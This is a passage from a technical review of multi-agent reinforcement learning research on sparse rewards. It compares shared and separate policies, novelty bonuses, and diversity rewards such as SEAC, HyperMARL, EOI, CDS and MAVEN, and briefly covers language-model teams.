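
1. A fixed random network compresses each rover's observation into four numbers. The numbers for all the rovers, side by side, describe the team's situation.
2. A second, counterfactual description replaces one rover's four numbers with those from its previous step, as if it had seen nothing new.
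3. For each description, the algorithm finds the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the situations in memory. It keeps the larger of the two distances as a radius.
4. It counts how many of that rover's own past observations lie within the radius of its current observation, *n*_act, and of its previous one, *n*_cf.
5. It computes ψ(*n*_act + 1) − ψ(*n*_cf + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

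A rover is meant to receive a larger reward when its actual observation fits the team's joint behaviour better than the counterfactual one does. However, the published algorithm sets the reward to log(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the actual observation's fit minus the counterfactual's. This keeps the reward positive but makes it fall as *x* rises. If a rover moves from a spot with nine past observations nearby to one with two, *x* is −1.33 and the rover receives 1.56. If it moves the other way, it receives 0.23. As written, the algorithm rewards rovers more for moving to less familiar places. Teammates affect the reward only through the radius.

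Teams rewarded with CCL, either alone or mixed with individual entropy, learned to meet at the point. The results are averages over ten runs. CCL also worked in teams of three, four and six rovers where every rover had to be present. In the version with two points, teams rewarded with the mixture learned fastest.

It is hard to tell which part of the reward did this. In the rover tasks, Aydeniz and colleagues also multiplied the novelty reward by a point's value whenever a rover came within observation range of that point. A rover can then learn that the place matters before the team has ever met there. This multiplier appears in the formulas for CCL and the mixture but not in the one for individual entropy. CCL also beat individual entropy in three smaller games against an opponent, where the reward had no such multiplier, so the multiplier can't explain all of CCL's advantage.

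### Helping by standing still

An agent can also help its team explore without going anywhere new. Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, tested this with doors that open only while an agent stands on a switch. In the simplest task, one agent has to stand on a switch to let the other into the next room. The second agent then has to stand on a switch inside to let the first one in. Neither earns anything until both are in the room, when each earns 100.

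Rewarding an agent for visiting cells it has rarely visited discourages it from standing on a switch while a teammate explores the room beyond. Jiang and colleagues set the novelty of a cell to 10/√*n* after *n* visits, so an agent on a cell it has visited 10,000 times earns 0.1 per step, while its teammate earns 10 for every new cell in that room.

Their method, MACE, makes two changes. First, each agent broadcasts its novelty, a single number per step, and every agent earns the sum. The agent on the switch then earns about 10 per step while its teammate explores. Second, each agent earns an extra reward for actions that are linked to a teammate's later discoveries:

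*z* × log(*p*(action | observation, *z*) / π(action | observation)).

Here *z* is the novelty that the teammate goes on to find, π is the agent's policy, and *p* is how often the agent took that action in cases where the teammate found that much. Suppose an agent steps towards the switch 25% of the time overall, but 50% of the time in cases where its teammate went on to find a lot. The logarithm is log(0.50/0.25) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the agent earns an extra reward for that step. If the action makes no difference to the teammate, the two probabilities are equal and the extra reward is zero.

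Jiang and colleagues tested these parts on three door tasks, with five to eight seeds each. Agents rewarded only for their own novelty solved none of the tasks. Adding up the team's novelty helped, and the full method did best. In the simplest task, the extra reward was highest around the switch.

The results varied more in other games. In a kitchen where two cooks must pass ingredients over a counter, summing novelty helped more than the reward for influence. In a StarCraft battle of three units against three, agents rewarded for their own novelty learned to win every time in three of eight runs. Agents with the same reward learned nothing in a battle where one unit has to run from the enemy while the other shoots. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents can explore more independently in the three-against-three battle because one unit's behaviour doesn't affect whether another can fire.

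In the door tasks, the agents need different roles for a while but must end up in the same room, so the tasks fit neither "apart" nor "together". MACE gives each agent credit for what its teammates discover, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart the agents should be.

### Trying new combinations

The methods so far reward agents for where they go. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead count combinations of actions. During training, the agents choose one after another in a fixed order, although they then all act at once. Each agent adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action:

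bonus = *c* × √(2 log *N*(*s*, earlier choices) / *N*(*s*, earlier choices, action)).

*N* is the number of times that combination has occurred in state *s*, and *c* sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose two robots at a fork have gone left-right 50 times, right-left 50 times, left-left once and right-right once. Robot 2 has gone left and right 51 times each, so its own counts don't favour either direction. But of the 51 times robot 1 went left, robot 2 went right 50 times and left only once. If robot 1 goes left again, robot 2's bonus for left is about seven times its bonus for right, so the robots are likely to go left together. If they had always gone the same way before, the same formula would push them to split up.

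Zhao and colleagues tested this in a game where eight agents each choose one of three actions. One of the 6,561 combinations gives a reward 90% of the time, and the others do so less often. The best combination is picked at random, so the game favours neither similar nor different behaviour. Over 50 seeds, agents whose bonuses depended on earlier choices quickly found the best combination, while agents with independent bonuses were slow and unreliable.

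The advantage varied in larger tasks. In a level-based foraging task with four agents and three items, average return was 0.41 with the conditional bonus, 0.23 with independent bonuses and 0.16 with a third version that only added a reward for rare joint actions. On a sparse task where agents spread out over landmarks, the reward for rare joint actions did almost as well as the conditional bonus (0.75 against 0.79), while independent bonuses scored 0.59. Across the six sparse tasks, the conditional bonus had the highest average return of the four main methods that Zhao and colleagues compared, which included MAVEN, a method that encourages varied team behaviour.

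### Good exploration with one shared policy

The next experiment used no novelty reward, and all the agents ran the same policy. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave a team a goal and let it learn from whatever outcomes it reached. In a StarCraft battle, the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero.

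The method trains one network to encode an agent's observation and action, and another to encode an outcome. Training moves the two encodings closer when the outcome followed the action, and further apart when the outcome was picked at random from memory. The policy then favours actions whose encoding is close to that of the goal. A lost battle is still useful for training because it shows which actions came before the enemies' health fell.

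Nimonkar and colleagues compared this with IPPO and MAPPO on five battles, with five seeds each. These baselines received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. At its best point in training, the goal-reaching team won between 84% and 100% of the time in every battle. IPPO never won. MAPPO won 36% of the time in the simplest battle and never in the other four. Two methods designed for sparse rewards, MASER and LAGMA, won at most 1% of the time in the one battle where the researchers tried them.

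The agents changed tactics well before their first win. They began by running away, then learned to stand still and shoot, and by 2 million steps had tried several strategies without winning. Later they learned to concentrate their fire and to fight differently depending on their unit type. More randomness did not help MAPPO in the battle where Nimonkar and colleagues tested it. MAPPO still never won when they added noise to its actions or its network weights, or rewarded it for acting more randomly.

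A homogeneous team can therefore find a rare reward in tasks where standard methods fail, so behavioural diversity, as SND measures it, isn't necessary. But the study didn't compare a shared policy with separate ones, so it doesn't rule out that diversity would help. The goal-reaching team also learned from the enemies' health during lost battles, while the baselines learned only from wins. The method did even better when the goal was the full observation instead of total enemy health, so it didn't depend on a designer choosing that one number, but it still had a learning signal that the baselines lacked.

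To test whether the agents specialised, Nimonkar and colleagues also hid information about unit types. Hiding an agent's own type made little difference, but hiding every unit's type in one battle cut the win rate to 0%. They note that the network had not been trained on such inputs, so it may have failed because the data was unfamiliar. If the units did specialise, they did so within one shared policy.

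### Richer policies for each agent

Agents can also explore better if each one's policy can favour several actions at once, which a Gaussian policy can't do. Zhang, Balim and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a game to show how this limitation can trap a team.

Each agent chooses a number. Choosing 0 earns nothing, numbers near 0.5 or −0.5 earn about 0.2, and most numbers in between lose reward. Numbers near −0.5 also give an agent up to a 0.5% chance of success, and the team reaches its best outcome only if all the agents succeed at once. A Gaussian policy that starts centred on 0 narrows around 0, because widening or moving it means choosing more numbers that lose reward. A policy with several peaks can favour 0.5 and −0.5 without choosing much in between.

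Under the paper's assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that *n* agents with Gaussian policies have at most a 0.45ⁿ probability of ever reaching the best outcome. This bound is about 4% for four agents and about 1 in 2,900 for ten. The agents all need the same kind of action in this setting, so the remedy is to give each one a richer policy, and they don't have to differ from one another.

Their practical method uses diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action over a series of small steps. The resulting actions can cluster around several values. Diffusion policies had the highest average return on seven of eight standard tasks with continuous actions, each run with three seeds. The gains were largest in two StarCraft battles, with returns of 2.00 and 1.97, compared with 0.86 and 0.77 for the best baseline. The gains were small on tasks where agents jointly control a walking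 robot. In a direct comparison, the same algorithm reached a return of about 2 with diffusion policies and about 0.65 with Gaussian ones.

Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because they are standard benchmarks, not because their rewards are rare, so the results are better evidence about exploration in general than about the claim. They also suggest another reading of Pac-Men. If the shared policy had four peaks instead of being Gaussian, it could favour all four corridors at once, and the team's SND would still be 0. However, the robots would still need memory to commit to one direction.

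### Did the agents' policies differ?

None of these six studies reports a distance between agents' policies, such as SND. Iqbal and Sha count treasures and show videos, and Aydeniz and colleagues show heat maps of where the rovers went. Zhang and colleagues come closest by plotting the action distributions of two agents at a single state.

Where agents go is a poor measure of behavioural diversity, because agents that share a policy can still spread out. In the grid treasure tasks, for example, agents see any teammate within three cells, so two agents could separate by both following the rule "move away from your teammate".

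The studies also never varied how much the policies could differ while keeping everything else the same. Iqbal and Sha gave every agent its own policy network under all five rules. Jiang and colleagues never let agents share parameters either, so their unsuccessful teams were as free to differ as their successful ones, and that freedom was not enough to solve the door tasks.

The experiments therefore support a related claim, that coordinating exploration can make a large difference when rewards are rare. Burrowing agents probably learned different policies, since they started in the same room and pushed into different regions. If so, diversity may have helped them share out the treasures. Measuring SND on the trained teams would have been an easy way to check whether their policies differed.

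## Do separate policies learn faster than one shared policy when rewards are rare?

The most direct way to test whether behavioural diversity helps is to train one team with separate policies and another with a shared policy, and see which learns sooner. But this comparison changes two things at once, because separate policies let the agents differ and also leave each policy with less data to learn from.

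Suppose four robots search for an object that the team finds only once every 10 episodes, and a policy needs 20 finds before it can find the object reliably. A shared policy learns from all four robots' finds, so it needs 200 episodes. If the robots have separate policies, each policy learns only from its own robot's finds, which come once every 40 episodes, so it needs 800. Now suppose that behaving differently makes the team find the object twice as often. The separate policies would then need 400 episodes, which is still twice as many as the shared policy needs.

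### Separate policies with pooled experience

One way round this is to let each agent keep its own network but learn from its teammates' experience too. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this method SEAC. Agent *i* adjusts its policy π*ᵢ* to reduce the loss

*L*ᵢ = −δᵢ log πᵢ(*a*ᵢ|*o*ᵢ) − λ Σ *w*ₖ δₖ log πᵢ(*a*ₖ|*o*ₖ),

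where *o* is an observation, *a* is the action taken, and the sum runs over the teammates *k*. As before, δ is the error between the reward an agent expected and what it got, and agent *i* uses its own estimates to compute it. The first term is ordinary learning from the agent's own experience. The second makes the agent more likely to copy whatever worked for a teammate. The constant λ sets how much teammates' experience counts. At 0 the agents learn alone, and Christianos and colleagues used 1.

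The importance weight

*w*ₖ = πᵢ(*a*ₖ|*o*ₖ) / πₖ(*a*ₖ|*o*ₖ)

corrects for the fact that the teammate was following a different policy. Suppose robot 2 turns left 60% of the time in some situation and robot 1 does so only 40% of the time. Robot 2's experience then has too many left turns in it from robot 1's point of view, so each one counts for 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Each right turn counts for 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

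Christianos and colleagues compared three teams:

- separate policies that each learn from their own agent's experience
- one shared policy, without an agent index, that learns from everyone's experience
- separate policies that each learn from everyone's experience (SEAC)

The experiments used four simulated environments with sparse rewards. In the warehouse, for example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing a requested shelf to a goal, and it has to put that shelf back in an empty space before it can fetch another. It sees only the nine cells around it. The table gives average scores over five seeds.

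| Task | Separate, own experience | One shared policy | Separate, pooled experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators, at least two needed to catch the prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| StarCraft, three against three | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, both agents needed | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Warehouse, 10×11, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |
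| Warehouse, 10×20, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |

Someone who saw only the first two columns of scores would conclude that separate policies make little difference outside the warehouse. The last two columns are the better comparison, because both teams learn from everyone's experience. There the separate policies did better on every task, and in the larger warehouse they made two and a half times as many deliveries. (The StarCraft scores mean little. A win was worth 1 and a defeat −1, and the agents that scored near zero had learned to run away.)

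Most of this advantage is in final reward, though, not speed. In the warehouse, SEAC's learning curve began to rise after roughly 1/*n* of the steps that *n* agents learning alone needed, which is about the speed-up expected from *n* times the data per policy alone. Christianos and colleagues observe that SEAC learned about as quickly as the shared policy, which then levelled off at a lower reward. This may be partly because a shared policy without an index can't express some behaviours.

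The predator task is the exception, and it is this study's best evidence for the claim. The shared policy trained on every agent's data but never learned to catch the prey, while SEAC learned to in every seed. The task is also closer to a matching task than a splitting one, since two predators have to reach the same prey at the same time. However, MADDPG, which reinforces only an agent's own actions, scored 2.04, so pooled experience wasn't necessary.

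### How different were the agents?

SEAC's agents stayed fairly similar. Most of the importance weights lay between 0.5 and 1.5, where a weight of 1 means that two agents were equally likely to take the action. This range allows for some difference, as with the two robots that turned left 60% and 40% of the time, but the agents don't look like a team with fixed roles. They differed because their networks started from different random weights, and because each had its own small bonus for acting randomly.

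SEAC pulls agents' policies together. In the XOR game, for example, two agents win by picking different actions. Suppose agent 1 picks left 60% of the time and agent 2 picks right 60% of the time. Agent 1's own experience favours left, because its partner usually picks right. But agent 1 also learns from agent 2's experience, which favours right because agent 2's partner usually picks left. When λ is 1, the two effects cancel out on average, and the agents' policies stop moving apart. SEAC is therefore a poor method for tasks where agents can't tell their roles from their observations, and its success elsewhere can't depend on very different policies.

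In a later overview of their group's work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022) mention that the distinct behaviours of SEAC agents help with exploration. The original SEAC experiments measured reward but didn't measure exploration separately.

Another explanation from Christianos and colleagues is that pooling makes the agents improve at the same rate. When agents learn alone, one often gets ahead. In the warehouse, that agent then makes all the deliveries, leaving the others few chances to learn. With predators, a skilled hunter can't succeed if its partner is still wandering about. This can explain why SEAC beat agents that learned alone, but not why it beat the shared policy, because agents that share a policy improve at the same rate by definition.

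### The opposite result

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), by Georgios Papoudakis and the same three researchers, seems to contradict this. It compares shared and separate networks for nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Sharing gave higher average returns in every environment except some simple matrix games. The averages were too noisy to be conclusive, but on individual tasks sharing seemed to help more as rewards became sparser.

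The table shows warehouse results for the four algorithms that learned something there. Each cell gives the highest average return over five seeds, first with a shared policy and then with separate ones. IA2C is an independent actor-critic method much like the one Christianos and colleagues used. MAA2C is a version that estimates future reward using the full state of the warehouse.

| Algorithm | Small warehouse, 2 robots | Small warehouse, 4 robots | Larger warehouse, 4 robots |
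|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 8.2 / 5.6 | 26.3 / 18.0 | 6.5 / 3.1 |
| IPPO | 20.2 / 8.7 | 31.8 / 14.1 | 19.8 / 5.8 |
| MAA2C | 8.4 / 6.2 | 32.5 / 31.6 | 10.3 / 5.0 |
| MAPPO | 21.2 / 17.5 | 49.4 / 38.7 | 27.0 / 13.8 |

The shared policy outperformed separate policies in all twelve comparisons. With four robots, it earned between 1.0 and 2.3 times as much reward in the small warehouse, and between 2.0 and 3.4 times as much in the larger one, where a robot is less likely to deliver the right shelf by chance. Papoudakis and colleagues also expect sharing to help more with fewer agents, because rewards are then rarer, but these results don't clearly support that. Going from four robots to two in the small warehouse raised the ratio noticeably for MAA2C and lowered it slightly for MAPPO.

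Foraging showed a similar pattern. With MAPPO, sharing a policy made almost no difference on a 10×10 grid with three agents and three items (0.99 against 0.98). On a 15×15 grid with three agents and five items, the shared policy scored 0.77 and the separate policies scored 0.49.

Papoudakis and colleagues think sharing helps because the shared network trains on more experience. This is the confound from the start of the section, and it should get worse as rewards get rarer, because losing three-quarters of the successes harms learning more when there are only eight than when there are a thousand.

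### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include four robots in the larger warehouse and an actor-critic method that learns independently, so their scores there are a useful comparison.

| Study | Separate, own experience | One shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Christianos and colleagues | 13.75 | 9.53 |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | 3.10 | 6.54 |

One obvious difference between the studies is that Papoudakis and colleagues gave the shared network an agent index, which should have helped it. But the shared network scored 31% lower than in the other study, so the index can't be the main reason for the reversal. Any explanation also has to account for the much larger drop in the separate policies' score, which was 77% lower.

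The difference in how the robots were rewarded probably matters most. Christianos and colleagues rewarded each robot for its own deliveries, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues gave every robot the team's reward. With a team reward and four equally good robots, three out of four rewards a robot receives are for something a teammate did. A robot has to see many deliveries before it can tell which of its own actions mattered, and a separate policy has only a quarter of the data that a shared policy has. Christianos and colleagues did check that agents learning alone could cope with a team reward, but only in the easiest version of the warehouse.

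Tuning may also help explain why the two studies' results differ. Christianos and colleagues tuned their settings only for separate policies learning alone in the warehouse and reused them for the other two methods, which puts the shared policy at a disadvantage. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately in each environment. The choice of algorithm matters too, since the advantage of sharing was much larger with IPPO than with the other algorithms.

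Papoudakis and colleagues used the set-up more relevant to the claim about rare rewards, which concerns a team with one common reward. In that set-up, separate policies that learn from their own experience mostly do worse than a shared policy. The SEAC results suggest that this is because each separate policy has less data to learn from, and that separate policies can do better than a shared one when they have as much data. But neither study used a team reward to compare separate policies trained on pooled experience with a shared policy that has an index, so this is still a guess for teams with a common reward.

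### When agents' updates get in each other's way

Apart from any effect on exploration, separate networks can also help by preventing an update that improves one agent's behaviour from spoiling another's. A shared network can have this problem even if it has an agent index. At the crossing, teaching a shared network "go north if you see an empty patch and you are robot 1" changes many of the same weights that it uses for "go south if you see an empty patch and you are robot 2".

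*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared separate policies with one shared policy in two ten-step games. In both games, agents see what everyone did on the previous step. One game rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. The scores are averages over ten seeds.

| Agents | Different actions: separate / shared / shared with index | Same action: separate / shared / shared with index |
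|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 / 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 / 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.32 / 1.00 / 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 / 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.14 / 1.00 / 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 / 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 1.00 / 0.55 |

A shared network that receives each agent's index can represent a perfect solution to both games, but it learned neither well. As expected, separate networks were better at the game that requires agents to choose different actions and worse at the one that requires them to choose the same action.

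In the first game, separate networks may have been ahead with many agents simply because they started out different. The plain shared policy scored about 1/*n* with *n* agents, which fits a game where the score is the share of distinct actions and all agents choose the same one. If the game does work that way and there are as many actions as agents, sixteen agents choosing at random would score 1 − (15/16)¹⁶ = 0.64, exactly what the separate networks scored.

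To find out why the index worked so badly, Tessera and colleagues compared how each agent's experience changed the shared weights, and found that the changes partly opposed each other. When the network received only the index, without the observation, the changes became almost independent and the agents scored higher, even though they had less information.

HyperMARL, the method they propose, keeps the index and the observation apart. One network, called a hypernetwork, takes an agent's label and outputs all the weights of that agent's policy, and the policy then sees only the observation. The hypernetwork's update is

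Σ *J*ᵢ *Z*ᵢ,

summed over the agents. *Z*ᵢ is the change that agent *i*'s experience calls for in its own policy, averaged over everything it observed. *J*ᵢ translates this into a change to the hypernetwork and depends only on the agent's label. The noise in each agent's experience therefore averages out before it can mix with anyone else's.

Tessera and colleagues tested this on Dispersion, the sparse-reward task where four robots have to go to different pieces of food. A shared network with an index did poorly, even with longer training, while separate networks learned the best solution. HyperMARL did as well as the separate networks and reached a similar SND. Its performance dropped when the researchers fed the observation into its hypernetwork along with the index. On Navigation, which has dense rewards, the shared network with an index did about as well as separate ones in teams of two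 and four, even when each robot had its own goal. Tessera and colleagues think the dense rewards are the likely reason.

This is one of the few comparisons between sparse and dense rewards, and it supports the claim, but it isn't controlled because the two tasks differ in more than their rewards. HyperMARL also trains one set of weights on all the robots' data, so the indexed network's trouble on Dispersion came from how the robots shared parameters rather than from sharing them at all.

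Conflicting updates can explain slow learning after a team's first reward but not a delay in reaching it, because δ and the updates stay near zero until then. If separate networks reach their first reward sooner than an indexed network, better exploration is a plausible reason. If both teams reach it at the same time and the indexed network then falls behind, interference is more likely. Tessera and colleagues report returns over training, which don't distinguish these cases.

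### The same effect with a single agent

A lone agent has no teammates, so any benefit it gets from separate networks can't come from differences between teammates. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) studies tasks that change between known phases. In one task, an agent has to swing a pendulum to a different angle in each phase. It can use a single network that takes the current phase as an input, or a separate network for each phase. Loussouarn and colleagues prove that both options can represent the same behaviour, so any difference in results must come from learning.

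With ten identical phases and 5 million steps of training, the single network did much better than the separate networks. Each separate network got only about 500,000 of those steps, and splitting the data brought no benefit because the phases were identical. The separate networks needed at least 10 million steps in total to come close. As Loussouarn and colleagues moved the target angles further apart, the separate networks began to outperform the single one.

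Loussouarn and colleagues also tested why the single network fell behind. In a task where flying platforms have to cover moving crowds of users, a wider or deeper network didn't close the gap, so a lack of capacity wasn't the problem. Two standard methods for removing conflicts between updates didn't close it either, and the measurements showed little direct conflict. They instead attribute the gap to "gradient dilution". If the updates for *M* phases point in unrelated directions, the combined update has a similarity of only 1/√*M* to the update for any one phase. The formula gives 0.71 for two phases and 0.22 for twenty, and they measured 0.675 and 0.195.

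The same arithmetic should apply to a shared network that has to learn a different behaviour for each agent. Separate networks would then have an advantage that grows with the number of behaviours, whether or not rewards are rare. So when a team with separate networks wins on a splitting task, some of its lead may not come from searching as a team.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) provides less evidence on this question than its title suggests. Weng and Lee had 900 agents on a grid play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where two players do well by cooperating but each does better by cheating the other. All the agents shared one network. Across 30 seeds, cooperation fell as the agents acted more randomly during training. When Weng and Lee split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, more randomness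 no longer steadily reduced cooperation.

But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define a collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups, compared with 55% for the single network. The agents were also rewarded individually at every step, so they had neither a common goal nor rare rewards. The most useful result is that the single network's cooperation held up much better when the agents could observe both the current level of randomness and how far training had progressed. This suggests that the network lacked information and didn't necessarily need to be split.

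### Teams of language models

The same choice arises when several copies of a language model work on a problem together. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such teams on mathematics and programming problems. In one set-up, three voters each write a solution and an aggregator picks or combines an answer. In another, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator can send it back. Every role receives the same reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

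Each team started from a frozen model and trained either one adapter (a small set of added weights) for all roles or one for each type of role. The team attempted each problem eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than average. If all eight failed, there was nothing to reinforce, so a hard problem created the same difficulty as food that no agent has found.

Teams with separate adapters learned faster in nearly every comparison and usually reached a higher peak. For example, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the voting team solved 50.9% of the mathematics problems with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one. Each result comes from a single training run, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as ties.

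Zeng and colleagues traced the shared adapter's slower learning to how much each role counts in the shared update. The training method averages over the tokens in each output, which are the small pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. A token in a 100-token verdict therefore counts 50 times as much as one in a 5,000-token solution. The aggregator's short outputs dominated the update, and the voters, who solve the problems, learned slowly. When they corrected for length in the voting team, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak, then got worse, as the separate adapters had.

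Exploration by different agents is unlikely to explain these results. The three voters used the same adapter in both versions of the team, so separate adapters did not make the voters differ from each other. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) also compared shared and separate models in *Stronger-MAS* and concluded that the better choice depends on the task, but they rewarded each agent for its own part of the work as well as for the team's result.

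The voting results also suggest that separate policies don't help most when rewards are rare, since their advantage was smallest with the model that succeeded least often. Before training, the voting teams solved 12% of the mathematics problems with the smallest model, 31% with the middle one and 53% with the largest. After training, separate adapters led by 0.2, 4.4 and 8.8 points. On the programming problems, they led by 1.4, 2.2 and 2.5 points. Larger models differ in other ways too, so the difference in success rates may not explain this pattern.

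## Does rewarding agents for being different help them find rare rewards?

Giving each agent its own network allows a team to become diverse but doesn't ensure it will. Some researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward for being different. Unlike DiCo, this bonus also gives agents a learning signal when the task gives no reward, and that signal alone could speed up learning.

### A reward for being recognisable

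Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier to guess which agent made a given observation. Their method, EOI, rewards agents for being easy to recognise. Agent *i* earns

*r* + α*p*(*i*|*o*ᵢ),

where *r* is the team's reward, *p*(*i*|*o*ᵢ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right agent, and α sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose robot 1 makes 70% of all visits to the north corridor and each of its three teammates makes 10%. Given an observation from that corridor, a well-trained classifier assigns robot 1 a probability of 0.7. If α is 0.2, robot 1 earns an extra 0.14 for each step it spends there, while robot 2 would earn only 0.02. Robot 1 therefore learns to go north more often, which raises the probability the classifier assigns to it and so increases its bonus.

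Unlike a novelty reward, this bonus is highest in places an agent already visits often. Once agents have begun to drift apart, it keeps them in separate regions by rewarding each one for returning to its own.

The process needs some initial difference between the agents to amplify. Jiang and Lu therefore also train the classifier to give confident answers, and to give similar answers for observations that one agent makes within a few steps of each other. When they started all four agents with identical networks, EOI did about as well as before with these two additions and considerably worse without them.

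Jiang and Lu's main test used an earlier version of Pac-Men than the one by Li and colleagues. Four agents with separate networks had 30 steps to eat dots in a maze with four rooms, and found out only at the end how many the team had eaten. With QMIX, a standard method that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team, three agents went to the same room. When Jiang and Lu added EOI to QMIX, each agent went to a different room. The bonus rose sharply before the task reward did, which suggests that the agents became different first and ate more dots as a result.

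In another maze, wind pushed two agents towards a dot on the right. Both agents learned to eat that dot, and then the diversity bonus led one of them to go left, where it found a second dot. Agents trained with QMIX alone never ate more than one dot. This fits the idea that diversity helps a team break a shared habit.

Jiang and Lu also made Pac-Men's reward sparse by setting it to the smallest number of dots eaten in any of the four rooms, so a team that emptied three rooms and missed the fourth earned nothing. QMIX learned slowly, while EOI reached the reward earlier. Agents in both teams had separate networks and could have represented the solution, so this result is more direct evidence than most that rewarding difference helps agents find rare rewards. However, the task rewards agents only when they spread out, and EOI's bonus gave its agents a signal that QMIX's agents lacked.

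EOI also depends on what the agents can see. In Bettini and colleagues' version of Pac-Men, all four robots see the same nine empty cells while they search, so the classifier could identify them no better than chance. Jiang and Lu suggest that the classifier could use an agent's history instead.

### Differing only where it pays

Li and colleagues call their method CDS. It rewards agents for how much their identity reveals about their trajectory, the sequence of things they see and do. The measure is the mutual information

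*I*(τ; id) = *H*(τ) − *H*(τ|id),

where τ is the trajectory, id is the agent's identity and *H* is entropy. If four robots each keep to their own corridor, the choice of corridor has an entropy of 2 bits across the team and 0 bits once we know which robot it is, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If every robot picks a corridor at random, knowing the robot doesn't help, and the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0.

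To turn this into a reward for each step, Li and colleagues add up two terms:

log [*p*(*a*|τ, id) / *p*(*a*|τ)] + log [*p*(*o*′|τ, *a*, id) / *p*(*o*′|τ, *a*)].

The left-hand term compares how likely this agent was to take action *a* with how likely the average agent was. The right-hand term makes the same comparison for the next observation, *o*′. Suppose robot 1 goes north 80% of the time and its three teammates go north 20% of the time. The average is 35%, so robot 1 earns log(0.80/0.35) ≈ 0.83 for going north, and a teammate earns log(0.20/0.35) ≈ −0.56 for doing the same.

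Each agent estimates an action's value by adding a shared part and an individual part. A penalty keeps the individual part small, so the agents share what they learn unless differing is worth the penalty.

In Li and colleagues' Pac-Men, the paths to the four rooms are 4, 8, 12 and 8 cells long, the same proportions as in the Cambridge version. The team earns 1 for each dot and loses 0.1 on any step when no agent eats. CDS agents spread out over the four rooms and learned faster than agents trained with EOI or MAVEN. The individual parts of their networks had the most influence while the agents were travelling to the rooms, and the shared part mattered more once they were inside. This makes sense, because the agents need to go to different rooms but can all search a room in the same way.

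CDS also beat the other methods in three simulated football scenarios where only the final result earned a reward. In StarCraft, it led on four very hard battles and did about as well as the other methods on two easier ones. All these comparisons used five seeds.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

- **No individual networks:** in a football scenario, agents that shared everything and received an agent index did worse than agents trained with QPLEX, the method CDS builds on, even though they still earned the diversity bonus.
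- **No penalty on individuality:** performance dropped to about MAVEN's level in football and about QPLEX's in a hard StarCraft battle.
- **No reward for identity:** agents still earned a bonus for varied trajectories, but not for differing from each other. In the StarCraft battle, they did about as well as QPLEX.

The last experiment is the most useful for the claim because it suggests that the agents needed more than an extra signal. It is an imperfect control because removing the identity terms also changes the size of the bonus. The other two experiments show that a diversity bonus can fail if agents share too much or too little.

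### One plan for the whole team

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) addresses a weakness of QMIX, which assumes that the ranking of an agent's actions doesn't depend on what its teammates do. In one example, two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 10.4 if both choose A, 0 if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. When QMIX learns from all combinations equally often, the agents learn to choose C and earn 10. Mahajan and colleagues show that more random exploration can make QMIX less likely to learn the best action in games like this.

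At the start of each episode, MAVEN draws a value *z* and gives it to every agent for the whole episode, so each value can stand for a different joint plan. To make the plans differ, MAVEN maximises the mutual information between *z* and the team's trajectory. A separate policy learns which values of *z* lead to the most reward.

MAVEN has the whole team commit to one plan for each episode. Suppose it has learned four plans, one for each corridor, and each plan sends all four robots down that corridor together. If it picks a plan at random, the robots reach a crate in the north together in one episode out of four, compared with one in 256 if each robot picks its own corridor at random. The plans differ as much as possible, even though the robots following each plan all act alike.

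In a ten-step game that requires a precise sequence of joint actions, MAVEN learned the best solution, worth 13, while QMIX got stuck at 10 (medians over 20 runs). In a StarCraft battle with two routes to the enemy, Mahajan and colleagues closed the short route halfway through training. MAVEN's agents soon switched to the long one, but QMIX's never recovered. MAVEN did worse when *z* was drawn uniformly at random, and worse still when nothing encouraged the plans to differ.

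These results support committing to one joint behaviour within an episode and varying it between episodes. They provide little evidence about diversity among teammates, because MAVEN doesn't reward agents for differing from each other. Some of the improvement may also come from correcting QMIX's assumption about the values of actions, rather than from better exploration.

### Differences between teams

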